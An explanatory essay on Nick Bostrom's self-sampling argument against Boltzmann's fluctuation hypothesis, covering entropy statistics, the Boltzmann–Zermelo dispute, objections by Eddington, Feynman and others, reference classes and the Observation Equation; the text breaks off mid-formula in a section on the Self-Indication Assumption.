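# Bostrom's self-sampling argument against Boltzmann's fluctuation hypothesis

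## Boltzmann's hypothesis that our world is a chance fluctuation

In 1895 the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann (1844–1906) published an explanation for why the world around us is orderly. He suggested that the universe as a whole is uniform and lifeless and always will be, and that the stars and planets we see are in a rare patch where matter has by chance fallen into order for a while. Hardly anyone now believes this fluctuation hypothesis. Those who reject it usually argue that a fluctuation as large as the visible world is far less likely than a small one, which could have produced life just as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in chapter 5 of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), rebuilt this objection on the general rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers.

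### Entropy and fluctuations

The hypothesis relies on entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with a system's large-scale state. For example, the large-scale state of a box of 100 gas molecules can be described by the number in its left half. Only one arrangement puts all 100 on the left, while about 10^29 arrangements divide them evenly. The even split therefore has high entropy, and the state with every molecule on one side has the lowest possible. The formula for entropy is S = k log W, where W is the number of arrangements, log is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into the units of heat theory. The formula is on Boltzmann's tombstone, although he never wrote it down, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics* (2004).

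Moving molecules keep changing their arrangement. In nearly all possible arrangements they are spread almost evenly, so a gas that starts on the left side of its container soon spreads out, without any special force driving it, and stays that way for an enormously long time. An isolated system spends nearly all its time in its state of highest entropy, which is called thermal equilibrium. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never falls. On this account, the law holds with overwhelming probability but has exceptions. A chance, temporary drop in entropy in a system at equilibrium is called a fluctuation.

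The probability of a fluctuation follows from the definition of entropy. If every arrangement is equally likely, then a state with W₂ arrangements is W₂/W₁ times as probable as a state with W₁. Solving the entropy formula for W gives W = e^(S/k), so the ratio is e^(−ΔS/k), where ΔS is the drop in entropy. The physicist Sean Carroll (2017) gives the same formula in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, in units where k equals 1. Almost everything later depends on this exponential. The chance of finding all 100 molecules on the left is one in 2^100, or about one in 10^30. With 200 molecules, the drop in entropy doubles, which squares the probability to about one in 10^60.

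Boltzmann illustrated this with a lottery in a paper dated Christmas 1897, which Shim (2025) translated into English in *A commented translation of Boltzmann's work, "Ueber die sogenannte H-Curve"*. A player draws balls from an urn that holds equally many black and white ones, returns each ball after drawing it, and counts the white balls in every stretch of n draws. A plot of how far this count strays from half of n lies close to the axis nearly all the time and rises into a hump only where one colour happens to dominate. Boltzmann took n to be very large, but the effect already shows at n = 100, where about one stretch in 1.8 million has at least 75 balls of one colour and only one in 6 × 10^29 has all 100. Humps become rare so quickly as they get taller that a point at a given height is nearly always at or near the top of a hump, rather than on the flank of a much taller one.

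### The proposal of 1895

All this explains why entropy rises from a low value, but not why it is low now. If anything, it makes the low value harder to understand. The laws of mechanics allow any motion to run in reverse, so the counting applies to the past as well as to the future. If all we knew about an isolated gas was that it is now unevenly spread, we should guess that it was more even an hour ago. Price (2010), in *Time's Arrow and Eddington's Challenge*, points out that the statistics that make it unsurprising that entropy does not fall towards the future make it equally surprising that entropy does fall towards the past.

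Boltzmann addressed the question in an English article for *Nature*, reprinted in his collected papers, *Wissenschaftliche Abhandlungen* (1909). A critic, Culverwell, had objected that if Boltzmann's theory were right, all the energy in the universe would dissipate. Boltzmann agreed that the universe is heading that way, but called the reason it has not got there yet a "Salisburian mystery", after Lord Salisbury, who had dwelt on the mysteries of nature in an address to the British Association. He closed the article with an idea he credited to "my old assistant, Dr. Schuetz".

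The hypothesis assumes that the universe as a whole is in thermal equilibrium and stays there forever. Any one part of it has only a minute chance of being far from equilibrium, and the larger the departure, the smaller the chance. But the universe may be as large as we like. Suppose it contains M separate regions, each with probability p of being as ordered as ours. The chance that at least one of them is that ordered is 1 − (1 − p)^M, which is close to 1 once M is several times 1/p. Boltzmann made this comparison in words, without the formula. He said that we cannot imagine how improbable the state of our world is, but neither can we imagine how small a part of the whole our world may be. Our region would eventually return to equilibrium, and another region elsewhere would depart from it just as far. The regions far from equilibrium are the places "where visible motion and life exist".

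Boltzmann's argument depends on the assumption that creatures like us could not live at equilibrium. He also wrote that in a large enough universe it is no longer improbable for our world to be in its present state, but as worded this is a slip. Enlarging the universe raises the chance that some region is ordered, but the chance that a particular region is ordered stays at p. As Price says, explaining why the universe contains regions like ours is different from explaining why we find ourselves in one. The assumption about equilibrium explains why we do. Nobody is there to observe the regions at equilibrium, so every observer will find order around them, however rare ordered regions are.

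This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because someone must exist to have the evidence. A telephone survey that finds that everybody owns a telephone has a similar bias, though it comes from the survey method rather than the conditions for being alive. Carroll calls Boltzmann's use of the idea arguably the first application in modern science of the anthropic principle, the common name for such reasoning. He adds that the Roman poet Lucretius had imagined a similar cosmos in the first century BCE, with order arising out of the random motions of matter.

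### The dispute with Zermelo

Thirteen months after the *Nature* article, Boltzmann was writing as if he had no answer at all. He was responding to an attack by Ernst Zermelo, then an assistant to Max Planck in Berlin. Zermelo's *On a Theorem of Dynamics and the Mechanical Theory of Heat* (1896) starts from Henri Poincaré's theorem that, if the positions and speeds in a mechanical system cannot grow without limit, the system will, rare exceptions aside, repeatedly return to within any chosen distance of its starting state. Entropy therefore cannot go on rising, because it must lose any gain by the time the starting state recurs. Zermelo concluded that physicists had to recast the second law, or else recast or drop the mechanical theory of heat. Poincaré had taken the matter more lightly, writing in a passage that Carroll quotes that one would need only "a little patience" to see heat pass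 from a cold body to a warm one.

In his first reply to Zermelo, of March 1896, Boltzmann accepted the theorem but denied that it mattered. He estimated how long the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air would take to return to their starting state and got a number of seconds with many trillions of digits. By comparison, he said, if every visible star had as many planets as the sun, each planet had as many people as the earth, and every person lived a trillion years, the total number of seconds in all their lives would have fewer than fifty digits. He likened Zermelo to a dice player who decides his dice must be loaded because he has never thrown a thousand ones in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reply as "drenched in sarcasm and bitterness". Boltzmann did not mention Schuetz, and wrote that an answer to why the bodies around us are now in so improbable a state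 "cannot be given", and that one might as well ask science why anything happens at all.

Zermelo objected that the mechanical theory yields a one-way increase of entropy only if one adds that systems always start at or just past a peak of order, which is what Boltzmann was supposed to prove. Boltzmann's second reply to Zermelo, finished in December 1896, contains two responses. The main one is "assumption A", which he admitted was unprovable. It says that the universe, or at least a very large part of it around us, began in a very improbable state and is still in one. Most physicists and philosophers of physics now accept something close to this, called the Past Hypothesis. Boltzmann added that one can never expect an explanatory principle to have an explanation itself.

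A few pages later, for readers "who wish to give in to their natural impulses", Boltzmann returned to the fluctuating universe. He supposed that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and "therefore dead", but that here and there regions about the size of our galaxy, which he called worlds, deviate a good deal from equilibrium for some eons. Entropy falls in such worlds as often as it rises. He compared the direction of time to "down", which means towards the earth's centre on the earth's surface but has no meaning in space at large. A living being, he argued, calls the more ordered end of its world's history the past and the less ordered end the future, whichever way round they lie, so every inhabitant of every such world will find that entropy increases. Some would think it wasteful to suppose so much dead universe for the sake of one small living part. Boltzmann replied that he had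 once known a person who refused to believe in the distance to the sun because it meant so much empty space and so little life.

Boltzmann also called the speculation a matter of taste. In the lottery paper a year later, he does not mention the fluctuating worlds, and in Shim's translation he explains the second law by an ordered initial state of the world. So the hypothesis Bostrom later targeted was one of two that Boltzmann continued to consider, and he never committed himself to it between 1895 and 1898.

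### The objection before Bostrom

The problem with this hypothesis is the size of the ordered region. Boltzmann's worlds were as large as our galaxy, and life does not seem to need a galaxy. Suppose that a single ordered solar system would be enough, and that a suitable region has probability p of fluctuating into one. Drops in entropy in separate regions add up, so the probabilities multiply, and a galaxy of a hundred billion such systems has a probability of something like p^100,000,000,000. Since p is extremely small, lone solar systems would vastly outnumber ordered galaxies. The selection effect therefore explains why we are not at equilibrium, but not why we are so much further from it than we have to be.

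Boltzmann already had what he needed to raise this objection. In the *Nature* article, he argues that a point at a given height on the curve is most probably near the top of a hump, because taller humps are so much rarer. Applied to our world, this means that it is probably about as ordered now as it ever was, and that the still more ordered past we believe in probably did not happen. Price thinks that Boltzmann and Zermelo both understood the statistics by the end of their exchange, but that neither saw the problem this posed for the hypothesis.

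Price and Carroll both credit the Cambridge astronomer Arthur Eddington with seeing the problem, in a lecture that *Nature* printed in 1931. Eddington allowed for the selection effect. He said it would be unfair to count against the hypothesis the ages in which the universe is too disordered for anyone to live in, because 1931 is not a random date but belongs to a period with beings who can speculate about fluctuations. Even without those ages, the odds against the hypothesis are overpowering. If order arose by chance, a universe that contains mathematical physicists would, at any given date, almost certainly be as disordered as it can be while remaining "not inconsistent with the existence of such creatures". Ours is plainly more orderly than that. Eddington concluded that the order did not come about by chance, and that the best one could do with this "anti-chance" was to "sweep it up into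 a heap at the beginning of time", which is in substance Boltzmann's assumption A.

Price recounts that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker drew two further consequences from the argument in 1939. If less order is always more likely than more order, then our documents and memories most probably arose by chance in their present form, and the past they seem to record is an illusion. The fluctuation hypothesis also implies that looking further out into space should reveal no more order than we already had reason to believe in.

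Richard Feynman taught the spatial version to first-year students at Caltech. According to the blog post *Richard Feynman on Boltzmann Brains*, he described a box of mixed black and white molecules and asked whether the order of the world might be an accident like the order that would eventually appear in the box by chance. If it were, he said in the passage that Carroll reproduces, "we would not expect order anywhere but where we have just noticed it", and each new part of the world we looked at should be mixed up. Because the new parts are never mixed up, he inferred that the universe is not a fluctuation and that its order is "a memory of conditions when things started", though he granted that nobody yet understood why things had started that way.

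Eddington has to suppose that we know roughly how much order a physicist needs to survive. Feynman's version has the advantage of assuming only the order we have already seen, and astronomers test its prediction whenever they point a telescope somewhere new. But both men infer what we should expect to see from which fluctuations are most common, and neither gives a rule for that inference. A large enough universe at equilibrium would contain some ordered regions as big as ours, with people in them who see everything we see, so a defender of Boltzmann can reply that we are those people.

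## How self-sampling turns the size of the ordered region into evidence

The reply that we are the people in one of the rare large regions is a poor defense, because the same reply would protect any theory of a big enough universe from any observation. Someone somewhere in such a universe has every experience that a human being could have. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, treats this as a general problem for cosmology and proposes a rule to solve it, which he applies in his argument against Boltzmann.

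### Testing theories of a very big world

Bostrom calls a universe a Big World if it is so large and random that every possible human observation very probably occurs in it. One of his examples is Hawking radiation, the random radiation that black holes give off. Any object has some minute chance of coming out of a black hole, including a human brain in the state of reading a thermometer. If there are infinitely many black holes, then for any given experience, the probability that some brain has it is one. Molecules colliding in a gas cloud could form the same brain. Bostrom calls observers produced by random processes like these, instead of by evolution, freak observers.

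Now take two theories about the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. T₁ puts its temperature at about 2.7 K, which is what astronomers measure, and T₂ puts it at 3.1 K. Both describe a Big World. Let B be the statement that we live in a Big World and E the statement that someone observes 2.7 K. By Bayes' theorem,

P(T₁ | E & B) = P(T₁ | B) × P(E | T₁ & B) / P(E | B).

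E is practically certain on either theory. If T₂ is true, some freak observers will have the illusion of reading 2.7 K, and some people will live in a patch where the radiation happens to be cooler. Both probabilities in the fraction are therefore close to 1, and T₁ is as probable as it was before any measurement. Bostrom notes that the same derivation would make observation irrelevant to every scientific question if we believe that the world is big. He considers this absurd and looks for the mistake.

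Random processes that can produce a brain can also produce a laboratory, so every genuine observation, in which a real instrument causes the reading, also occurs somewhere. Insisting that our observations are genuine therefore does not help. Bostrom allows that superclusters of galaxies may be too large to arise this way, but that exception does not apply in Boltzmann's universe, where fluctuations produce ordered regions of any size.

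Bostrom locates the mistake in how E describes the evidence. We know not only that someone observes 2.7 K but that we do. T₂ makes it certain that someone gets this reading, but that does not make it likely that we do. To work out how likely it is, he needs a rule for turning numbers of observers into probabilities. Under his rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), we treat ourselves as random draws from our reference class, the set of observers among whom we count ourselves for this purpose. For simplicity, he includes everyone who will ever have lived and assumes that their number is finite. Nearly everyone who measures the radiation finds 2.7 K if T₁ is true, but hardly anyone does if T₂ is true, so the reading favours T₁, as astronomers always supposed.

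SSA is only advice about how confident to be, and does not require that a random process actually assigned observers their places. In *Anthropic Principles*, chapter 3 of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom objects to a similar principle of the astrophysicist Richard Gott because Gott wrote that one's location is "picked at random". Taken literally, this suggests something like God throwing darts at a map of the multiverse and creating a person wherever one lands. Boltzmann used the older anthropic principle, that we can find ourselves only where observers can exist, to set aside the regions at equilibrium. SSA goes further and lets us weigh the inhabited regions against one another, which Eddington and Feynman had done without stating a rule.

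### The argument against Boltzmann

Chapter 5, *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, uses T for Boltzmann's hypothesis, including the assumption that nobody can live at equilibrium. Small fluctuations are exponentially more common than large ones. A large ordered region will usually hold more observers than a small one, but not nearly enough to make up for its rarity. So if T is true, the vast majority of observers live in small ordered regions.

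Under SSA, the probability of our evidence given T equals the fraction of all observers who see an ordered region as large as ours if T is true. That fraction is extremely small. Bostrom compares T with a rival, T*, on which the whole universe has, on average, about as low an entropy as the part we can see. If T* is true, what we see is not unusual, so the evidence heavily favours T*.

Bostrom does not calculate the fraction, but a toy case with invented numbers shows how lopsided the comparison is. Suppose that ordered regions come in sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, that a region of size n requires an entropy drop of ΔS/k = 100n, and that it holds n observers. Regions of size n then occur with a frequency proportional to e^(−100n), and the number of observers in them is proportional to ne^(−100n). Observers in regions of size 10 are to observers in regions of size 1 as

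10e^(−1000) / e^(−100) = 10e^(−900), or about 1.4 × 10^(−390), to 1.

If our own region has size 10, this is also very nearly the likelihood of our evidence, because almost all observers live in regions of size 1, even though each region of size 10 holds 10 times as many. The two groups of observers would be equally large only if each region of size 10 held about 7 × 10^390 observers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

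A strong initial belief in T makes little difference either. Bostrom mentions someone who begins with a probability of 99.999999% for T and 0.000001% for T*, or odds of about 10^8 to 1. If T* makes our evidence nearly certain, these odds become 10^8 × 1.4 × 10^(−390), or 1.4 × 10^(−382), to 1. Even if T* gave our evidence a probability of only one in a trillion, the odds on T would be 1.4 × 10^(−370) to 1. To end up undecided in the first case, a person would need initial odds of about 7 × 10^389 to 1 in favour of T.

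### Sklar's reply

The philosopher Lawrence Sklar wrote in 1993 that a follower of Boltzmann has a "reasonable reply" to the objection about size: T implies that some large ordered regions exist, so our observations do not contradict it. Bostrom agrees that there is no contradiction, but answers that a sufficiently extreme improbability is in practice just as decisive. He says that both deduction and probabilistic inference constrain what we should believe. If a theory only had to avoid contradicting the evidence, no theory of a big enough universe could ever be refuted by evidence.

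Sklar thought the real difficulty was that, as far as we can tell, entropy increases in the same direction of time throughout the visible universe, whereas in Boltzmann's picture the direction should differ between regions. Bostrom calls this "a veiled reformulation" of the objection about size. A follower of Boltzmann can again reply that some observers live in regions where entropy increases in the same direction as far as they can see. If this reply answers the objection about size, it also answers Sklar's.

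He is nearly right. A large ordered region could consist of parts whose entropy rises in opposite directions of time, so Sklar's fact implies slightly more than that the region is large. If a region had N independent parts, each equally likely to run in either direction of time, the chance that they all agree would be 2^(1−N). The chance that all N parts are ordered is p^N, where p is the minute probability that one of them is. In the toy case p is e^(−100), so almost all the improbability comes from the region's size.

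### Whether we may treat ourselves as a random sample

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reject the step from fractions of observers to probabilities. They imagine one theory on which intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere greatly outnumber us, and another on which Jupiter is empty. If we were random samples from the solar system's intelligent beings, our being human would be strong evidence that Jupiter is empty, even if we had never looked. Hartle and Srednicki call this a "selection fallacy", since nobody selected us. They add that if noticing one's own humanity were a random draw, the two of them would have to count the evidence twice, because both are human.

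Hartle and Srednicki hold that we should ask only how probable it is, on a given theory, that our data exist at all. They illustrate this with a universe that goes through N cycles, each either red or blue, with a probability p that a given cycle contains observers. If R of the cycles are red, the probability that someone sees red is 1 − (1 − p)^R. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles and p is one half. The probability that someone sees red is practically 1 on a theory where all the cycles are red, and 0.999 on a theory where only ten are. Seeing red therefore gives us almost no reason to prefer the first theory, even though 99% of observers would see blue on the second. SSA would favour the first theory by 100 to 1. The two methods agree when observers are so rare that we are probably alone. If p is one in a million, for example, Hartle and Srednicki's formula also favours the first theory by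 about 100 to 1.

Boltzmann's universe is large enough to contain our data somewhere, so T does about as well as T* on Hartle and Srednicki's rule. But the rule also makes the background temperature untestable again. In a Big World someone is bound to get our data whether the true value is 2.7 K or 3.1 K, and Hartle and Srednicki accept that data cannot distinguish two theories if it is certain to exist on both. In a later paper, *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), they allow an additional assumption about which of the observers with our data we are likely to be, and propose to test it together with the theory. They thereby give up the idea that a theory needs no such assumption, but leave open whether we have to assume that we are typical.

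A follower of Boltzmann could use that freedom to assume that we live in an unusually large region. Someone who believes the cosmic background radiation is 3.1 K could likewise assume that we live in an unusually cool patch. We need a rule that stops people from choosing, for each theory, the location that best fits the data, and SSA provides one that applies to every theory. The Jupiter example still counts against SSA, though how much depends on whether jovians belong in our reference class.

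### Ćirković's defence

The astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts Boltzmann's statistics but questions whether a small region would be enough for life. *The Thermodynamical Arrow of Time* (Ćirković 2002) describes our origin as a chain of events, including the making of carbon in stars and the build-up of oxygen in the earth's atmosphere. Each event needs some minimum volume of space. Feynman's objection requires all these volumes to be far smaller than the observable universe, and Ćirković thinks only intuition supports that assumption. If the growth of cosmic structure is a necessary link and takes up the whole observable universe, no smaller region will contain observers. He also considers that life may be extremely unlikely to start, with a chance of perhaps 10^(−3000). It might then need much more room than one pond on one planet, and might have reached the earth from elsewhere (panspermia).

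The improbability of life gives no reason to believe that observers can arise only in regions at least as large as the observable universe. If that were true, Bostrom's argument would fail, since every observer would see a region at least as large as ours. But although life may need an enormous number of attempts, T provides them in separate small regions. Suppose that in the toy case each unit of ordered space has a small chance q of producing life. This reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor q in regions of every size, so the ratio is still 10e^(−900). Panspermia would raise it only to 100e^(−900). If life that starts anywhere in a region of size 10 spreads through the whole region, such a region is ten times as likely as a region of size 1 to come alive and then has ten times as many observers.

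The point about cosmic structure is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what is physically necessary, but it assumes that observers could arise only as they did here. In a fluctuating universe, a star and its planets can come together by chance without any galaxies forming first, and this requires a far smaller drop in entropy than a whole observable universe does. Observers can therefore arise without the earlier stages of our own history, so the largest volume involved in that history does not determine how large the ordered region must be. Patel and Lineweaver (2017), in *Solutions to the Cosmic Initial Entropy Problem without Equilibrium Initial Conditions*, think that one galaxy, or even one star with planets, would presumably be enough. They add that as the universe ages, light reaches us from regions that we could not see before. These regions played no part in our being here, yet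 they are as orderly as the rest.

In *Anthropic Fluctuations vs. Weak Anthropic Principle*, Ćirković grants that fluctuations as large as ours are a small share of those that create observers, "at least in the spatial sense". He says the problem goes away because, on Boltzmann's picture, most of our evidence about the wider universe is probably false. This removes the objection by denying that the ordered region is large, but its large size was what Boltzmann wanted to explain.

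In the 2002 paper he also admits that the original hypothesis is indefensible in its literal form, because our universe is much too young for so large a fluctuation. He replaces the single universe with a multiverse of separate domains, nearly all at equilibrium, and calculates that the multiverse would need at least e^(1.9 × 10^121) domains for us to expect one like ours. But he keeps Boltzmann's statistics, so adding domains doesn't change the proportion of each kind. Domains with barely enough order for life would still outnumber domains like ours as overwhelmingly as small regions outnumber large ones. Gryb and Friederich (2025), in *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus*, find the hypothesis unconvincing, partly because entropy around us appears to be much lower than our existence requires.

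### What the rival theory explains

T* beats the fluctuation hypothesis because it assumes what Boltzmann set out to explain. If the whole universe is about as orderly as our surroundings, the order around us is unsurprising, but the order of the universe remains unexplained. The usual way to complete the account is to add the past hypothesis, the modern form of Boltzmann's assumption A that the universe began with very low entropy. In *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, Chen (2020) sets out the full theory, which combines the past hypothesis with the laws of motion and a uniform probability distribution over all the microscopic arrangements compatible with the initial state. Entropy increases from nearly all of these arrangements, so the theory explains why ice melts and gases spread. *Taming Entanglement* (2025) describes this combination as a common view.

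Why the universe began that way is a separate question. Chen cites the physicist Roger Penrose's estimate that the initial state takes up only about one part in 10^(10^123) of the space of possible arrangements. Gryb and Friederich quote Price, who admitted in 2002 that a solution to this puzzle was "not yet in hand". They also mention the philosopher Craig Callender, who doubts that we should demand an explanation.

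Penrose's figure suggests a better defence of Boltzmann than Sklar's reply. Bostrom's argument succeeds unless the prior probability of T* is absurdly small, and Boltzmann's own way of counting makes it that small. In the toy case, a universe in which a thousand units of space are all ordered has a relative probability of e^(−100,000). Compared with that, the factor of 10e^(−900) against T is trivial. If this is the right way to assign a prior to T*, T is still far more probable than T*.

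Patel and Lineweaver give a reason to think that it is not. Boltzmann's statistics describe where a system ends up after it has moved among its possible arrangements for a long time. A universe in its first state has not done this, and nobody knows of a probability distribution over the ways a universe can begin. Gryb and Friederich report that, even in highly simplified models, different ways of counting have led to estimates of the probability of inflation, a burst of rapid early expansion, that differ by up to 85 orders of magnitude. Some philosophers treat the past hypothesis as a candidate law of nature, in which case the number of arrangements it excludes is little evidence of whether it is true. These points make it reasonable to give T* a prior that is not absurdly small, but they do not show that a much smaller prior would be a mistake.

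Chen points out that a universe that starts with low entropy and lasts forever will reach equilibrium, and if it can then fluctuate, small ordered regions will eventually hold far more observers than the early period did. Defenders of the past hypothesis therefore have to add the Near Past Hypothesis, the assumption that we live in the early period. Chen argues that a defender of fluctuations may then add the assumption that we live in a region with the kind of order we see. With these additions, the two theories make our present evidence equally likely, and since Chen finds them about equally simple, we should give each a probability of roughly one half.

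That draw does not restore the world Boltzmann described, because Chen's version of the fluctuation theory still implies, as von Weizsäcker concluded in 1939, that the past we remember is most probably an illusion. *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) points out that recovering the remembered past requires the further assumption that we live well after the bottom of a particularly deep fluctuation. Both sides in Chen's comparison also abandon SSA over the whole history of the universe, on which Bostrom based his verdict. T* as Bostrom words it does not need their extra assumption, provided that its average entropy covers time as well as space, because a universe that spent nearly all its history at equilibrium would have a much higher average. But T* then requires both a low-entropy beginning and a universe that does not go on producing observers by fluctuation for long enough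 that they outnumber the rest.

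## Which observers have to be counted

In chapter 5 Bostrom counts everybody who will ever have lived. A reference class that wide has consequences he finds hard to believe, and Bostrom (2005) illustrates them with a story about Adam and Eve. A serpent tells the couple that if Eve has a child, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which would be an extraordinary coincidence, whereas if she has none, they are the only two people ever. The serpent concludes by Bayes' theorem that they can sleep together without worrying. The serpent's arithmetic is correct if everyone is in the reference class. Suppose the couple start with a 10% probability of pregnancy, and that a pregnancy would lead to 10 billion people in all. Without any change in Eve's body, the probability then drops to about 2 in 100 billion.

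### Observer-moments

According to Bostrom, SSA ignores the fact that we know which part of our life we are living through, as well as which observer we are. In *Observation Selection Theory*, chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias*, he therefore replaces observers with observer-moments, which are brief time-segments of an observer. Each observer-moment should reason as if it were a random draw from the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, a man with severe amnesia, the only observer who ever exists, spends two hours in one room and one hour in another. At any point he should think it two-thirds likely that he is in the first room. The answer is the same whether observer-moments last five seconds or an hour, provided they are all equally long.

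Counting observer-moments instead of whole observers allows different parts of one life to have different reference classes. Before they decide, Adam and Eve do not know whether Eve will conceive, whereas their descendants would know that she did. If the early observer-moments have their own reference class, every member of that class is early whether or not billions of people follow, so being early is no longer evidence about how many people will follow.

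Bostrom argues that people who learn a new fact can change classes like this because they also lose some knowledge. Before, they knew "I am now at the stage where I don't know the outcome", which is no longer true of them. Their new evidence is therefore not the old evidence plus one fact, so the usual rule for updating their earlier probabilities does not settle what they should believe. This shows only that separate classes are permissible. But if Adam and Eve may leave out their descendants, a follower of Boltzmann will want to leave out the people in small ordered regions.

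### The Observation Equation

Bostrom puts the new rule into a formula, the Observation Equation:

P_α(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ [ P_α(w_σ) / |Ω_α ∩ Ω(w_σ)| ], summed over every σ in Ω_h ∩ Ω_e.

- α is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, and P_α is its probability function. P_α(w) is the prior probability it gives to a possible world w.
- h is the hypothesis and e is the evidence.
- Ω_h is the class of all possible observer-moments of whom h is true, and Ω_e the class of those of whom e is true. If h is a theory about the world as a whole, Ω_h contains everyone in every possible world where the theory holds.
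- σ stands in turn for each observer-moment that belongs to both classes, and w_σ is the world it lives in.
- Ω(w_σ) is the class of all observer-moments in that world.
- Ω_α is α's reference class, which here includes merely possible observer-moments. The vertical bars count members, so the denominator is the number of members of the reference class that exist in σ's world.
- γ is the same sum taken over the whole of Ω_e. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

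In effect, we divide each world's prior probability equally among the members of our reference class in that world. We then keep only the shares of those who have our evidence, and calculate what proportion of the remaining probability lies in worlds where h is true.

Bostrom applies this to two equally probable theories, each of which puts one observer in each of three rooms. Two of the observers have black beards on theory A, but only one does on theory B, and the rest have white beards. You find that your beard is black. If all the observers are in your reference class and each counts as one observer-moment, each black-bearded observer contributes 1/2 ÷ 3 = 1/6. Theory A's two black-bearded observers contribute 1/3 in total, and theory B's one contributes 1/6. The sum, γ, is 1/2, so the probability of A is 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3. The argument against Boltzmann has the same structure, with seeing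 a large ordered region in place of having a black beard.

### Why the narrowest class makes evidence useless

The simplest way to block the serpent's argument is to count only observer-moments that are subjectively indistinguishable from your own. Someone with a pain in the toe would then be in a different class from someone with a pain in the finger. In the three-room case, your class would shrink to the black-bearded observers. Theory A has two of them, each with a share of 1/4, and theory B has one, with a share of 1/2. The shares now total 1/2 under each theory, so your beard is not evidence for either.

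If n observer-moments in a world w have your evidence and nobody else there is in your reference class, each gets a share of P(w)/n, and the shares add up to P(w) whatever n is. Worlds in which nobody has your evidence drop out, and all the others keep their prior probability. Every theory on which someone is certain to have your evidence therefore gives that evidence a likelihood of one.

If we used the narrowest class, our data would not count for or against Boltzmann's hypothesis, as on Hartle and Srednicki's rule, because the likelihood would just be the probability that our data exist at all. Bostrom rejects this class because, like that rule, it makes the temperature of the background radiation untestable. A usable class has to include some observers whose evidence differs from ours.

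There are also limits on what a reference class can include. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, ask instead what counts as an observer, and illustrate the limits with two absurd answers. If only five-toed bipeds count, no evidence could make you doubt that you are one. If rocks count as well as living things, the fact that you are alive is strong evidence that there are few rocks.

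### What the argument against Boltzmann needs

Bostrom suspects that no rule determines one correct class between these extremes. In *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, chapter 11 of the book, he therefore asks how wide a class each argument needs. The argument against Boltzmann works even with a narrow class, as long as it includes observer-moments that differ from ours only in seeing a somewhat smaller ordered region. If Boltzmann was right, these vastly outnumber those that see a region as large as ours.

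In chapter 5's toy case, where we live in a region of size 10, we can exclude observers in regions of sizes 1 to 8. The ratio of observers in regions of size 10 to those in regions of size 9 is then 10e^(−1000) to 9e^(−900), or about 4 × 10^(−44) to 1. This is much less extreme than 1.4 × 10^(−390), but it would still outweigh the starting odds of 10^8 to 1 in favour of Boltzmann's hypothesis.

With real quantities, the difference in order can be far smaller than a tenth of the region, and almost any difference that a person could notice is enough for the argument. When one gram of ice melts in a room at 20 °C, total entropy rises by about 0.08 joules per kelvin, which is 6 × 10^21 in units of Boltzmann's constant k. Fluctuations therefore produce the room with the ice already melted about e^(6 × 10^21) times as often as they produce it with the ice still frozen.

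A follower of Boltzmann could still restrict the reference class to people who see a region at least as large as ours. The likelihood of our evidence would then be close to one. Bostrom discusses a similar restriction in biology, where the class includes only those who think their planet is about 4.5 billion years old. That class would stop us from learning anything from how long evolution took. He rules out such classes by requiring that observer-moments not be placed in different classes because of irrelevant differences, but he admits that he cannot define "irrelevant".

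The case of Adam and Eve suggests how to tell the difference. Their descendants already know whether Eve had a child, so they no longer face the couple's question. But people in a slightly smaller ordered region are as uncertain as we are about whether their world is a fluctuation, and they have to settle it by the same kind of reasoning. The only reason to leave them out of the reference class is to protect the theory. Bostrom briefly considers a similar test, which puts observer-moments in the same reference class if they apply the same rule, though he notes that it is hard to say when two people are following the same rule.

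### Why Bostrom ranks the argument so highly

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing prior probabilities. Someone with strange enough priors could look at all our data and still believe that the moon is larger than the earth. We still consider it well established that the moon is smaller, because no reasonable person has such priors. Likewise, Bostrom considers an anthropic argument rigorous if it works for every reference class a reasonable person could use. By this standard, he ranks the argument against Boltzmann highest, along with the argument that we are not freak observers. He ranks arguments about how hard it was for intelligent life to evolve somewhat lower.

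The Doomsday argument treats our place in the order of human births as a random draw. Being about the 60 billionth human then raises the odds of a total of 200 billion humans, rather than 200 trillion, by a factor of a thousand. The argument is weak because it requires a reference class that includes people of the far future, whose concerns may be nothing like ours and whose minds may run on quite different hardware, and Bostrom thinks we are free to leave them out.

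In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), the statistician Radford Neal objects to comparing the choice of a reference class with the choice of a prior. He points out that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a choice of reference class does not, so it should not affect what we believe about the world. He also shows that narrow classes can make people disagree even when they share all their information. Suppose there are 10 observers of type Y on either of two theories, but 100 of type X on the first and 10 on the second, and that as many X's as possible are paired with Y's. If an X with a partner counts only X's in her class, she will favour the second theory by 10 to 1, because most X's would be alone on the first. Her partner, a Y who counts only Y's, expected to be paired on either theory and so has no reason to prefer one.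 Sharing information will not bring them to agree unless they put both types in the same class.

This is a serious problem for Bostrom's solution to the paradoxes, which depends on letting people use different reference classes. It is a much smaller problem for his argument against Boltzmann, since widening the class to include every observer only makes Boltzmann's hypothesis less probable.

### Giving extra weight to large populations

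The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) offers another answer to the serpent's argument, without narrowing the reference class. Under this rule, one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. SIA therefore greatly raises the probability of pregnancy, because pregnancy would lead to many descendants, and this increase exactly cancels the reduction due to being early.

SIA changes the argument against Boltzmann as follows. Let N be the number of observers on a theory and f the fraction of them who have our evidence. Using SSA alone, the odds of Boltzmann's theory T against its rival T* are

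P(T) × f_T : P(T*) × f_T*.

SIA multiplies each side by the number of observers, which gives

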